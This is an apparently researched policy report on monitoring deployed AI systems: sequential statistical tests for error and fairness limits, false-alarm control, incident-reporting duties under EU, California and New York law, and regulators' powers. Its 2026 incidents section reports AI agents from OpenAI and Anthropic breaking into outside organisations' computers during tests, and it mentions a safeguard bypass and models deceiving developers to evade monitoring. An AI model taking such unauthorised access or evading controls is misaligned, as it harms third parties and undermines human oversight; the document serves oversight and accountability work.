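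One solution is to divide the 5% between the tests, for example by allowing each of twenty tests a 0.25% chance of a false alarm. *Post-approval safety studies of vaccines in pregnancy* describes a similar method, in which researchers use part of a total error allowance each time they test the data, according to how much of the expected information has arrived. This works well when they know roughly how much data to expect. A monitor of hiring software may not know this, because the product could stay on sale for an unknown length of time.

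### Adding up the evidence

A sequential test keeps a running score that the monitor can check after every case. Abraham Wald developed the original version in 1945. For the CV screen, the monitor could compare the permitted error rate of 1% with a worrying rate of 3%. The score starts at 1. A wrong rejection is three times as likely at the higher rate, so each one multiplies the score by 3. A correct decision is slightly less likely at the higher rate, so each one multiplies the score by 0.97/0.99, or about 0.98. After *n* reviewed cases with *k* wrong rejections,

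score = 3<sup>*k*</sup> × (0.97/0.99)<sup>*n*−*k*</sup>

The monitor raises an alarm if the score reaches 100. Eleven wrong rejections in 350 cases give a score of about 175, which is enough, but ten give only 57.

The protection against false alarms comes from Ville's inequality, which the French mathematician Jean Ville published in 1939. Imagine a gambler who starts with $1 and bets that the system is over its limit, so that her money always equals the score. If the true error rate is exactly 1%, the average multiplier for the next case is

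0.01 × 3 + 0.99 × (0.97/0.99) = 1

The game is fair, so she can't profit on average, whatever rule she uses to decide when to stop. If her chance of ever reaching $100 were more than 1%, she would profit on average by stopping there, so her chance must be at most 1%. If the true rate is below 1%, the game is even worse for her.

A compliant system therefore has at most a 1% chance of ever causing an alarm, however often the monitor checks it and however long monitoring continues. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) defines a valid monitor as one that limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm in this way.

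The time to a correct alarm depends on how fast the score grows. At a true error rate of 3%, the logarithm of the score rises by an average of 0.03 × ln 3 + 0.97 × ln(0.97/0.99) = 0.0132 per case. Since ln 100 is 4.61, the alarm takes roughly 4.61/0.0132 = 350 reviewed cases on average. The exact average is about 30 higher because the last wrong rejection usually makes the score overshoot 100, and individual runs vary widely. The fifty employers together review 350 cases in less than a week, while a single employer would need almost nine months.

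### Which error rate to look for

The monitor chooses the 3%, and that choice affects which breaches the test can find. If the true rate is 2%, the score still grows, but an alarm takes about 2,300 cases. Below about 1.8%, the score tends to shrink, so a system with a 1.5% error rate would be in breach but would probably never cause an alarm. A test designed for 2% would need only about 1,200 cases to detect a true rate of 2%, and about 420 to detect a rate of 3%.

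The monitor can avoid relying on one guess by keeping separate scores for 1.5%, 2% and 3% and using their average, to which Ville's inequality also applies. Vaccine researchers had the same problem. *Real-Time Pharmacovigilance* (Gandhi, Iannacone and colleagues, 2025), a review by Pfizer employees, explains that Wald's test could delay or miss a signal if researchers looked for the wrong increase in risk. Many now use a version of the test that takes whichever increase best fits the data, with a higher threshold to compensate.

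The monitor also has to decide which cases to score together. In the month when the employers found 40 wrong rejections in 2,000 cases, a new score designed for a wrong-rejection rate of 3% would have ended at about 52, because cases from the 12 employers still using version 4 would have diluted the evidence. A score for version 5 alone, with 36 wrong rejections in 1,520 cases, would have passed 10,000.

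A good record can delay an alarm too. If version 4 made 14 errors in 2,000 cases, its score would fall to about one 80-billionth. If version 5 inherited that score and had a 3% error rate, the score would take about 2,300 cases to reach the alarm threshold of 100. Each version should therefore start with a new score. But each new score has a false-alarm chance of up to 1%, so the total over twelve monthly versions could reach 12%. Raising the threshold to 1,200 would bring the yearly total back to 1%, but a correct alarm would take about 190 more cases.

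*Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) reports simulations of a system that needed a new certificate after each of 100 updates. Without such an adjustment, a 5% error allowance for each update led to an alarm or a failed certificate with 99% probability. Dividing one allowance among the updates kept the total error under control.

### What the guarantee assumes

The calculation assumes that, for a compliant system, each reviewed case has at most a 1% chance of being a wrong rejection, whatever happened in earlier cases. Independent cases drawn at random meet this condition. If an employer reviewed only doubtful applications, the measured rate of wrong rejections would rise. Picking easy ones would lower it.

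Errors can also cluster. Suppose a college gives 30 students a CV template that the screen cannot read. If five of their applications appear in a row in an employer's sample, the score rises 243-fold, even if the year's error rate stays below 1%. Spreading the sample across employers and dates makes such runs less likely.

Ville's inequality does not protect against bad measurement. If reviewers wrongly count 1% of decisions as errors, a system exactly at its 1% limit will appear to have an error rate of about 2%, and the monitor will probably raise a false alarm. The monitor should therefore have a second recruiter read at least the cases that pushed the score over the threshold.

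### Choosing cases during an audit

Auditors often test a few cases, notice a weakness and look for more cases like it, instead of sampling at random. Zhou and colleagues report that such audits often use only 10 to 50 cases, and show how to keep a valid score when cases are chosen this way. They test the claim that the system meets a target accuracy in every group that makes up at least 5% of its queries. Before each answer, the auditor picks a group and in effect bets that the system will do badly on it. If the claim is true, no way of choosing groups can make the bets profitable on average, so Ville's inequality still applies.

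Zhou and colleagues first tried this on science questions, after giving a simulated AI system a weakness in chemistry. An auditor that already knew about the weakness could prove it with 15 to 25 answers. An auditor that had to locate the errors itself needed more answers, but did much better than auditors with a fixed sampling plan. They then tried the method on 81 clinical notes from which a language model had extracted information such as patients' housing and substance use. The model agreed with human readers 88% of the time overall, but only 58% in the worst of 28 categories. The auditor learned to concentrate on the weak categories without being told which category each case belonged to.

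The auditors with fixed plans often passed the faulty system, so a pass from a weak auditor is poor evidence that a system has no serious weakness. Targeted cases can't show whether the CV screen meets its overall 1% limit, because the auditor chose them to find errors. The monitor needs a random sample to check the overall limit and a targeted search to find problems in groups that the average might hide.

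### Monitoring fairness during use

A runtime fairness monitor is software that follows a system's decisions and updates an estimate of its bias after each one. Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues built such monitors for examples of bank lending and college admissions in *Monitoring of Static Fairness* (2025). The lending monitor estimates the gap between two groups' chances of getting a loan, with a margin of error. Each update took less than a millisecond.

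These monitors offer two kinds of margin. The narrower kind has, say, a 95% chance of containing the true gap at any one moment, while the wider kind has a 95% chance of containing it at every moment of the run. A monitor that may raise an alarm after any decision needs the wider margin, because repeated checks against the narrower one, like repeated ordinary tests, make a false alarm more likely.

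An outside monitor may see each applicant's group and the bank's decision but not the credit score behind it. Henzinger, Kueffner and Mallik (2023) showed in *Monitoring Algorithmic Fairness under Partial Observations* that the monitor can still estimate the gap between groups if the process has settled into a stable long-run pattern. The monitor also has to know an upper limit on how long the effects of the starting conditions last. In one example, a tighter limit gave more precise estimates. These assumptions are hard to meet for a CV screen that changes every month, and the monitor would have to start again with each version.

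A system's decisions can also change the people it later assesses. If a bank lends to people who cannot repay, their credit scores fall, and the gap between groups may widen even though the bank treated them equally. Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues (2023), in *Runtime Monitoring of Dynamic Fairness Properties*, tracked this gap in a simulation of lending, and a similar gap in a simulation of how an agency divides its attention between places. The estimates were precise, but calculating the lending gap required knowing how much each repayment or default changed the average score, and a real bank might have to guess that.

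In *FairMon*, Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2026) present a tool that lets an official write a fairness rule in one line and gives a warning whenever the measured gap exceeds a chosen limit. They applied it to real records of court defendants and to the Google Play Store's moderation decisions in December 2025, which EU law requires Google to report. Automated systems handled over 90% of the decisions about Italian and English content throughout the month. For German, the share often fell below 80% but came close to 100% at weekends. This difference is a useful lead for an investigator, but a fixed limit on the measured gap does not by itself control false alarms, and the share for a language with few decisions can vary widely by chance.

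Gaps close to the legal limit are the hardest to judge. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris, 2026) reports audits of models that predict whether someone earns more than $50,000. The share predicted to earn that much could differ between men and women by at most 5 percentage points, and each audit could use up to 4,000 queries. When the gap was 17 points, the audit found the breach after about 200 queries on average. When it was 9 points, the audit needed about 2,400 and reached no conclusion in more than a quarter of the runs.

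The audit did worse when it looked only at people who actually earned more than $50,000. With gaps of about 8 points, it was undecided in 70–80% of runs, whereas a single test on all 3,362 available cases was right every time. Pitsiorlas and colleagues also used stopping thresholds without a proven limit on false alarms. A law that relies on such audits should define what an undecided result means. If undecided counts as a pass, providers will benefit from limiting the number of queries.

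### When outcomes arrive late

The employers' blind reviews take a month, but it may take a year to learn whether a new employee is any good. In the meantime, a monitor can watch for changes in the applications and in the screen's scores. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, tested this approach on about 590,000 payment transactions, adding artificial changes and hiding for 30 to 180 days which transactions were fraudulent. A combination of indicators detected every change that altered the mix of transactions, but none of the changes that affected only which transactions were fraudulent.

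Similarly, if office jobs began to require different skills, applications might look the same even though the right hiring decisions had changed. Inputs can also change without causing harm. The hospital blood-culture tool stayed accurate through Covid, so an alarm based on changes in its patients would have been false.

Another option is to have a second AI model judge the cases nobody has reviewed, and to use a few human reviews to correct for its mistakes. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* on a language model that answered exam-style questions. At each step, the monitor had one answer with a human label and 15 that only the second model had judged. The average error since the start passed its limit at step 280. The combined method raised an alarm at about step 500, compared with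 step 530 for human labels alone. With a stronger second model, the alarm came at about step 450.

That is a modest gain, and most of the experiments allowed up to a 25% chance of a false alarm. But Zhang and colleagues prove that their limit on false alarms holds however inaccurate the second model is. Without the human labels, the limit would hold only under assumptions about that model's accuracy. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) describes a similar use of substitute labels in hospitals, where a language model extracts diagnoses from radiologists' reports. It also notes that an AI system's advice can change the outcome, so nobody may learn what would have happened without it.

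After an update, the monitor can reduce the number of human reviews by running the old and new versions on the same applications. Recruiters then need to read only the applications on which the versions disagree, since matching decisions can't show which version is better. In *Pay Only for Disagreement*, Balachandran (2026) tested this method on more than 14,000 simulated audits. The method detected 98.6% of harmful updates and raised no false alarms. More than half of the harmless updates needed no human labels, and audits that needed labels used a median of 327, compared with 2,906 for ordinary sampling.

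If versions 4 and 5 of the CV screen disagreed on 60 of 2,000 applications, recruiters would only have to read those 60 to learn whether version 5 was worse. They would not learn whether either version met the 1% limit, because both might reject the same qualified people. The monitor should compare each new version with the certified one, since small declines between successive versions could otherwise add up to a breach.

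Waiting for complete records is sometimes better. According to Gandhi and colleagues, some US vaccine studies delay each analysis by 12 weeks so that late records can arrive. That was too slow during the Covid pandemic, so researchers estimated the missing records from earlier patterns. A 12-week wait would also be too slow for the CV screen, because the provider would release about three more versions in that time.

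### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose an authority monitors 1,000 systems, of which 20 are in breach. Its test detects 90% of breaches and raises a false alarm for 5% of compliant systems.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In breach | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Compliant | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

Only 18 of the 67 alarms, or 27%, are correct. The test is fairly accurate, but compliant systems so outnumber those in breach that the small share wrongly flagged accounts for most of the alarms. An official who treated every alarm as proof would wrongly accuse 49 providers.

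Cutting the false-alarm rate to 1% would leave about 10 false alarms, so nearly two-thirds of alarms would be correct. The authority could also repeat the test on new cases before accusing anyone. If the second test were independent and equally accurate, about 16 true alarms and 2 false ones would remain. The new cases should go to different reviewers, who are less likely to make the same mistakes.

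It also helps to monitor the systems most likely to be in breach, such as those with a recent major update. If the authority could narrow the search to 100 systems that included all 20 breaches, the original test would produce 18 true alarms and 4 false ones.

### Who should set the threshold

The 1% limit is the rate of wrong rejections the law allows, while the score of 100 sets how sure the monitor must be that the system has exceeded that rate. A provider would want a high threshold for the score, and a monitor paid for each investigation would want a low one. The authority should set the threshold, because it can weigh the harm to applicants against the cost to providers and apply the same rule to competing products.

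Raising the threshold from 100 to 1,000 would cut the maximum chance of a false alarm from 1% to 0.1%. At a true error rate of 3%, it would also delay the alarm by about 175 reviewed cases. In that time the fifty employers would receive about 1,750 applications, and the screen would wrongly reject about 35 more people than the limit allows. If 2% of systems are in breach, the higher threshold would be worthwhile only if one false alarm did more harm than about 80 wrong rejections. A false alarm seems unlikely to do that much harm if it only leads to a quick check, but it could if it takes the product off the market.

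The authority has to fix the rule before it sees the results. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* simulated a monitor that set its tolerance after seeing each outcome, and the false-alarm rate was 15% instead of the intended 5%. A published threshold would also make it harder for a provider to negotiate a more lenient one after a bad month.

Old data can show whether a proposed threshold is sensible. *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems* describes how researchers at the Vaccine Safety Datalink, a US network of health organisations, tested a new method by replaying past records as if they had arrived week by week. The method quickly found the known link between an early rotavirus vaccine and a type of bowel obstruction. An authority could similarly replay past updates of several CV screens, including some with known faults, and count the false alarms and how many days passed before each correct alarm.

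### Graded alarms

The monitor could respond in stages, starting before the score reaches 100. Ville's inequality limits the chance that a compliant system ever reaches each stage.

| Score | Chance that a compliant system ever reaches it | What the monitor does |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | At most 10% | Checks the data and asks for more reviews |
| 100 | At most 1% | Raises an alarm with the provider and the authority |
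| 1,000 | At most 0.1% | Tells the authority that the case is urgent |

*The CUSUM chart method as a tool for continuous monitoring* explains why checking the data should come first. The study counted 27 newborns with low Apgar scores, a quick measure of health at birth, in a year, ten more than expected. Such a signal shows that the measured rate has changed, but not why. The records may be wrong, or the patients may be different. Yih, Fireman and colleagues (2011) found that some false signals in US vaccine monitoring were preventable, while others would occur in any active system. For example, early monitoring of the shingles vaccine Shingrix suggested a fivefold increase in Guillain–Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder, but the increase did not last.

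England has used a staged system to monitor hospital deaths. Researchers at Imperial College London tracked deaths in 122 groups of diagnoses and procedures at about 135 hospital trusts, the public bodies that run hospitals, according to *Investigating the association of alerts from a national mortality surveillance system*. They used a CUSUM chart, a running score that cannot fall below its starting point, so a long good record cannot offset a sudden decline. Such a chart will eventually give a false alarm even at a good hospital, so some false alarms were inevitable across more than 16,000 combinations of group and trust.

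The researchers therefore did not send every alert to the hospital. *National hospital mortality surveillance system* reports 860 alerts between April 2007 and October 2016. The researchers sent 654 of them to hospitals and withheld 206, but the national regulator received all 860. But the system was slow, and the letter to the hospital went out 13 to 22 weeks after the score crossed the threshold.

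### Harms too rare or too grave to count

A running score is of little use for some very rare harms. To be 95% confident that a harm occurs in fewer than one in a million uses, a monitor would need to see about three million uses without a case. If the harm is a death or a successful cyberattack, waiting for a second or third case would be hard to defend.

Experience with Covid vaccines supports acting on individual reports. Doctors in Israel and the United States reported cases of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, in young men after vaccination. *Recommendations to Enable Broader Use of Real‐World Evidence to Inform Decision‐Making* describes how statistical comparisons followed these reports. European regulators had also required manufacturers to compare the number of reported illnesses with the number expected without the vaccine. Serradell, Fretta and colleagues (2025), in *The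 use of observed-to-expected analyses as a signal detection tool*, found that these comparisons revealed no new safety problems but helped assess existing suspicions. The researchers work for vaccine manufacturers, which had to make the comparisons, but their explanation for the result is plausible. The expected numbers were often uncertain, and many reports lacked basic details such as the patient's age.

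An authority should list in advance the events that justify an alarm after one credible report. An AI agent that breaks into another company's computers, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face, belongs on that list. This will cause more false alarms, because some reports will be wrong, but a quick check does much less harm than a repeat of the event.

Paired CVs that differ in one detail can also confirm a single complaint. Suppose an applicant says the CV screen rejected her because she mentioned a disability. If version 5 always rejects her application with the disability mentioned and always accepts it without, the monitor has enough evidence to raise an alarm, even though it does not yet know how many other people the fault has affected.

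## From alarm to action

An alarm about version 5 helps applicants only if it reaches somebody who can get the system changed. The AI laws in force or about to start in the EU, California and New York rely on companies to report incidents and do not require outside monitors to send alarms. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that in July 2025 only China and the EU required such reports from companies for general-purpose AI. California and New York have since passed their own laws.

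### Who has to report, and how soon

Article 73 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority of the country where they happened. The provider must report as soon as it establishes that its system caused or probably caused the incident, and no later than 15 days after becoming aware of it (European Commission, *Article 73*). The limit is 10 days if somebody has died, and two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", roughly a breach that harms people in several member states. If the CV screen illegally discriminated against disabled applicants in five countries, the two-day limit might apply.

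Because two days is too short to find the cause of a fault, the provider can send an incomplete report first, perhaps giving only the version involved and the number of employers running it. Article 73 is in the same chapter as the monitoring duty, so its start date is just as uncertain.

Providers of the largest general-purpose models report to the Commission's AI Office under Article 55. The article sets no deadline in days and requires only that they report "without undue delay" (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 55*). The EU's voluntary code of practice sets a five-day deadline for the first report on a serious cybersecurity breach.

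The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) gives developers of models trained with more than 10^26 calculations 15 days from discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will give large developers 72 hours to report incidents, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

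| Law | Who reports | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 26(5), serious incident | The deployer of a high-risk system | The provider first, then the authority | Immediately |
| AI Act, Article 26(5), suspected risk | The deployer, which must also stop using the system | The provider and the authority | Without undue delay |
| AI Act, Article 73 | The provider of a high-risk system | The national authority | 15 days, or 10 or 2 in graver cases |
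| AI Act, Article 55 | The provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk | The AI Office | Without undue delay |
| California SB 53 | The developer of a frontier model | The Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours to a suitable authority if lives are in danger |
| New York RAISE Act | A large frontier developer | The state | 72 hours |

A short reporting deadline does little if the company doesn't know about the incident. The 15-day limits in Article 73 and SB 53 start when a company becomes aware of an incident, so a company that rarely looks for faults can leave one unreported for months without missing the deadline.

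### What is serious enough

The AI Act counts an incident as serious if it directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. In *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) point out that this definition depends mainly on harm that has already happened and leaves out near misses.

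California's threshold is much higher in most respects. A model escaping its developer's control counts as a reportable incident only if somebody is hurt. Other harm counts if it comes from a "catastrophic risk" (a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage). The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this materially increases catastrophic risk. This must be reported even if nobody is harmed, unless it happened in a test designed to provoke such behaviour. New York uses the same definition. Neither state's incident rules would apply to a discriminatory CV screen.

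Sidhu and colleagues note that other dangerous industries routinely collect reports of near misses, while AI has no widely used system for doing so. Requiring a full report on every near miss could overwhelm an authority with paperwork, as happened with medical devices. A short form in which the provider gives the date, the version, what went wrong and what prevented the harm would be more practical. The authority could ask for more detail if it started receiving similar forms.

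### Telling the provider first

An employer that suspects the CV screen is dangerous must tell both the provider and the authority. If it finds a serious incident, it must immediately tell "first the provider" and then the authority, according to the European Commission's *Article 26*. If it cannot reach the provider, it takes over the provider's duty to report under Article 73.

An employer has a good reason to call the provider first, because the provider can withdraw version 5 from all 38 employers that evening. But the call also gives the provider a chance to talk the employer out of reporting. Suppose ten employers notice that version 5 is rejecting disabled applicants, and the provider persuades nine of them that the cases are borderline. The authority receives one report, which looks like an isolated mistake. With all ten, it would see at once that the same version was failing in different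 companies.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) names early warning as an aim of incident reporting, so that authorities can spot harmful patterns. An employer would serve that aim better by sending one message to the provider and the authority at the same time. This would take no extra work, and the provider could still act that evening. An independent monitor should send its alarm to both for the same reason.

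### What a provider gains by staying silent

Suppose that reporting an incident would cost a provider €2 million in repairs, legal fees and lost customers. If it says nothing and nobody finds out, it pays nothing. If somebody does find out, it loses €15 million. With a chance of discovery *p*, silence costs an average of *p* × €15 million, so a provider that cared only about money would report when

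*p* × €15 million > €2 million

or when *p* is above about 13%. That may be a high bar for a fault like version 5's, because rejected applicants rarely know that they were qualified.

Either doubling the penalty to €30 million or halving the cost of reporting would lower the threshold to about 7%. Halving the cost may be easier. The first report could be short and confidential, and the authority could fine providers less if they came forward promptly. But it should not forgive the fault, or providers would have less reason to prevent faults. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that the Commission does not treat a report on a general-purpose model as an admission of wrongdoing, which also lowers the cost of reporting.

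Actual penalties may be far below €15 million. For small and medium-sized companies, the AI Act caps most fines at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is lower. For a CV provider with a turnover of €20 million, the cap is €600,000. In California, SB 53 allows civil penalties of up to $1 million, according to BillTrack50. If reporting cost $2 million, a developer that cared only about money would rather pay a single $1 million penalty than report, even if it were certain to be caught. Lawsuits, lost contracts and public anger would have to provide the rest of the deterrent.

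The economic model in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* treats incident reporting as a source of evidence that the provider does not control. In its worked example, the chance of harm is 37% when customers find it hard to switch providers and there are no independent audits. It falls to 27% when switching becomes easier, and to zero when independent audits are added. These percentages come from numbers chosen for illustration, so they don't predict what a law would achieve. But the model supports the simpler calculation above, because in both, a penalty based on evidence works only if somebody can find the evidence.

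### Employees and the public

A company's employees are the people most likely to find out about an incident it has concealed. If 20 employees know about it and each independently has a 1% chance of telling an authority, the chance that at least one does is 18%, which is high enough to make the financial provider report the incident. With ten employees, the chance is just under 10%, and the provider would stay silent. Protecting whistleblowers can therefore change a company's decision even if no employee comes forward.

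SB 53 bars frontier developers from punishing covered employees who take certain concerns to the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law or that a catastrophic risk poses a specific and substantial danger to the public. An employee who wins a retaliation suit can recover legal fees. SB 53 would not protect an analyst at a CV provider, but in the EU the general whistleblowing directive could, because it covers breaches of the AI Act.

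California also lets members of the public report critical safety incidents. The Office of Emergency Services must review developers' reports, but it may choose whether to review reports from the public. Skipping public reports saves time, but the office could miss the only evidence of an incident the developer has hidden. Outsiders found most of the failures in the study of 480 public incidents. Inside a company, people can also notice what software misses. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

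Complaints become much more useful once the authority matches each one to a version of the system, as in the nurse's case. Five applicants who each suspect a different employer of unfair treatment may all have been assessed by version 5 of the same system.

### OpenAI's incidents in 2026

In July 2026, during an internal test, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's computers. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) reports that Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and that OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. OpenAI made the incident public on 21 July and also told the AI Office. By then the duty to report serious incidents had applied for almost a year, but the Commission could not enforce it until 2 August. Its new powers, according to Tech Policy Press, are to investigate, order corrections and impose fines.

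In early September, the Commission confirmed that it had received a serious incident report from OpenAI, but it did not say when the report had arrived or which article it came under (Hennis, 2026, *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*). Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether OpenAI reported without undue delay.

Sources also disagree about what the report covered. Hennis says it was about a German website that OpenAI's agents had taken over. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* says OpenAI reported the Hugging Face intrusion but not the incident with the German site. Euractiv is more likely to be right, because lawyers writing in October also describe a notification to the AI Office about Hugging Face.

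Later in September, independent researchers reported that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May and had tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the site for harmless tasks and to collect public information, and that it could not confirm the researchers' claim. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but had received no formal report. That same week, OpenAI disclosed other cases of unexpected behaviour by its models and announced an internal procedure for reporting such cases faster.

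In October, the AI Office sent formal requests for information to OpenAI and to Anthropic, whose model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily but that the Office judged them insufficient. The Office wanted more detail about the intrusions and asked whether they had affected any organisations in the EU. A formal request is stronger than a voluntary one because the Commission can fine a company for an incomplete or misleading answer.

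By 6 December 2026 the Commission had not opened formal proceedings. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a Bloomberg report that investigations of both companies could start in December or slip to January. The Commission said only that it was still assessing their replies.

### Did the law require a report?

*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Act required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face intrusion, but that it may not cover future incidents. The intrusion damaged another company's security, which could count as serious harm to property. The code of practice that OpenAI signed in 2025 also treats a serious cybersecurity breach as reportable.

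Other lawyers point to the exemption for research. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains that the Act excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. OpenAI's agents escaped during an internal test. If the test used only unreleased models, the company could argue that it had no duty to report the escape. If one of the models was already on the market, the argument would be weaker for that model.

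The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. A supporter of reporting could argue that the test became a real-world one when the agents reached another company's computers. OpenAI could reply that real-world testing means a planned trial, and nobody planned this one. The Act's wording fits OpenAI's reply better, but the result is strange, because a company that deliberately tested its agents on outsiders would have to follow the rules, while one that failed to contain them might not.

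The RubyGems incident is harder to bring within the Act even without the exemption. If the agents only collected public information, there was no serious harm. If they tried to exploit a flaw and failed, it was a near miss, which the Act does not require companies to report. Hennis notes that the code of practice mentions near misses three times, but only as something for developers to consider when they assess risks or update their safety documents. Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be reading the reporting duty narrowly, which would not necessarily break the law.

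The Commission may be able to act without settling any of this. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, which would breach a different duty. But the same exemption might apply to that duty too. The law could avoid the argument in future by requiring a report whenever an AI agent enters an outside organisation's computers without permission, regardless of whether it does any damage or the model is on sale.

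### What the authority does with a report

Under the AI Act, an authority should take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving an Article 73 report. These can include withdrawing or recalling the system, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025). The next table gives a possible timetable for version 5, supposing that most of the applicants it wrongly rejects are disabled.

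| Step | What the authority does | When |
|---|---|---|
| Triage | Ranks the alarm by the number of people affected, the harm to each and whether anyone can undo it | Day 1 |
| Information demand | Orders the provider to keep a copy of version 5 and hand over its logs, and the employers to send their reviewed cases | Day 1 |
| Verification | Confirms which employers ran version 5 and has a second recruiter reread the wrong rejections | Days 2–4 |
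| Its own test | Runs the same applications through versions 4 and 5 | Days 4–6 |
| Correction | Orders the provider to fix the fault or restore version 4 | Day 7 |
| Restriction | Bans automatic rejections until the screen passes a retest | If the correction fails |
| Withdrawal | Takes the screen off the market | If no restriction makes it safe |
| Fine | Punishes the breach, or the failure to report it | Months later |
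| Appeal | Defends its decision in court | After any order or fine |

Most first alarms may be false, so the authority must verify an alarm before issuing any order that would heavily burden the provider. But it must demand information immediately, because the next update may erase evidence. Article 73 forbids the provider to change the system in a way that could affect later investigation of the causes, unless it tells the authority first. Reading this rule too literally could keep a faulty version running. If the provider saves a complete copy of the faulty version and notifies the authority, it can restore the previous one the same day.

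Because the provider updates the screening tool every month, the order should name the fault as well as the version. It could bar any version that wrongly rejects more than 1% of reviewed applicants, or that rejects disabled applicants more often than equally qualified others. The order would then still apply after the next update.

Correction should also reach the people already harmed. The 38 employers put about 15,200 applications a month through version 5, and at the rate the reviewers found, it wrongly rejected about 360 people. The reviewers read only a tenth of the applications, so they identified 36 of those people. Recruiters could find many of the others by reading only the applications that version 5 rejected but version 4 would have accepted.

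EU product law normally gives a company at least ten working days to respond before an authority issues an order, which is longer than the seven-day limit. In an ordinary case, the authority could start with measures such as preserving evidence and asking for a voluntary return to version 4, then hear the provider before imposing anything lasting. In an urgent case, it can act first and hear the provider immediately afterwards. The provider can also challenge the order in court, but the order should normally stay in force unless a judge suspends it. Otherwise, the provider might release several more versions before the court decides.

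For general-purpose models, the Commission carries out these steps itself. It can demand documents, test a model, and order the provider to restrict or withdraw it. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with €20 billion in sales could be fined up to €600 million, a far stronger deterrent than the €600,000 a small CV provider might face.

### Restricting one use

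An authority can restrict a system without withdrawing it, as California did in November 2026. Several of Waymo's driverless cars had entered a stretch of freeway closed for construction, and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. On 11 November the state barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Waymo says there were no injuries or collisions. The company then paused driverless freeway rides across the country, but its cars were still giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026).

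Driverless cars need California's permission to operate there. The state could therefore move quickly, without having to prove in court that Waymo had harmed anyone. It also acted on near misses, which would not have triggered a report under the AI Act's definition of a serious incident. The equivalent for the CV screen would be a ban on using it to screen nurses while employers continued to use it for office jobs.

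Waymo can reasonably object that the ban may have moved some passengers into more dangerous cars, if its overall safety record also holds on freeways. In its own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. But a good average can hide a serious weakness in one situation, as it could with the CV screen. A restriction only on freeways near roadworks would have been narrower still, but it would have required cars that could reliably recognise roadworks, and the incidents gave reason to doubt that they could.

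An authority can also restrict more than it means to. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, after someone demonstrated a way around their safeguards. Perez reports that Anthropic could not sort users by nationality and withdrew both models from everyone. The company disputed the order, saying the method was narrow and already known. Access returned in stages, and the public model was available worldwide again on 1 July, after Anthropic trained a filter to block the method.

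A register could help to prevent such accidents. The provider could state in its entry whether it can switch the system off separately by country, customer, use and version, so that an official would know which restrictions were possible. An order restricting the system should state what the provider must show to have the restriction lifted, such as a month of applications with no sign of the fault.

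### Whether a monitor should be able to suspend a system

All these powers belong to an authority, but an independent monitor will usually know about a fault sooner. To study how often anyone intervenes in time, Perez had two language models from different companies classify about 1,400 incidents of harm from AI. In roughly 80% of the 1,213 incidents kept for analysis, nobody stopped the system. Where someone could have stopped it, they mostly lacked legal or institutional authority in cases of economic and social harm, and technical means in cases involving physical harm or AI agents. The true share of systems that people stop could be much higher, because a system stopped early may never appear in a collection of harms.

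Perez also examined forty laws, guidelines and other rules from the US, Europe and Asia. Only seven contained binding requirements about stopping AI systems, and none fully explained how to coordinate a stop, what evidence to keep and when the system could start again. Letting monitors stop AI systems without settling these matters could cause as much trouble as it prevented.

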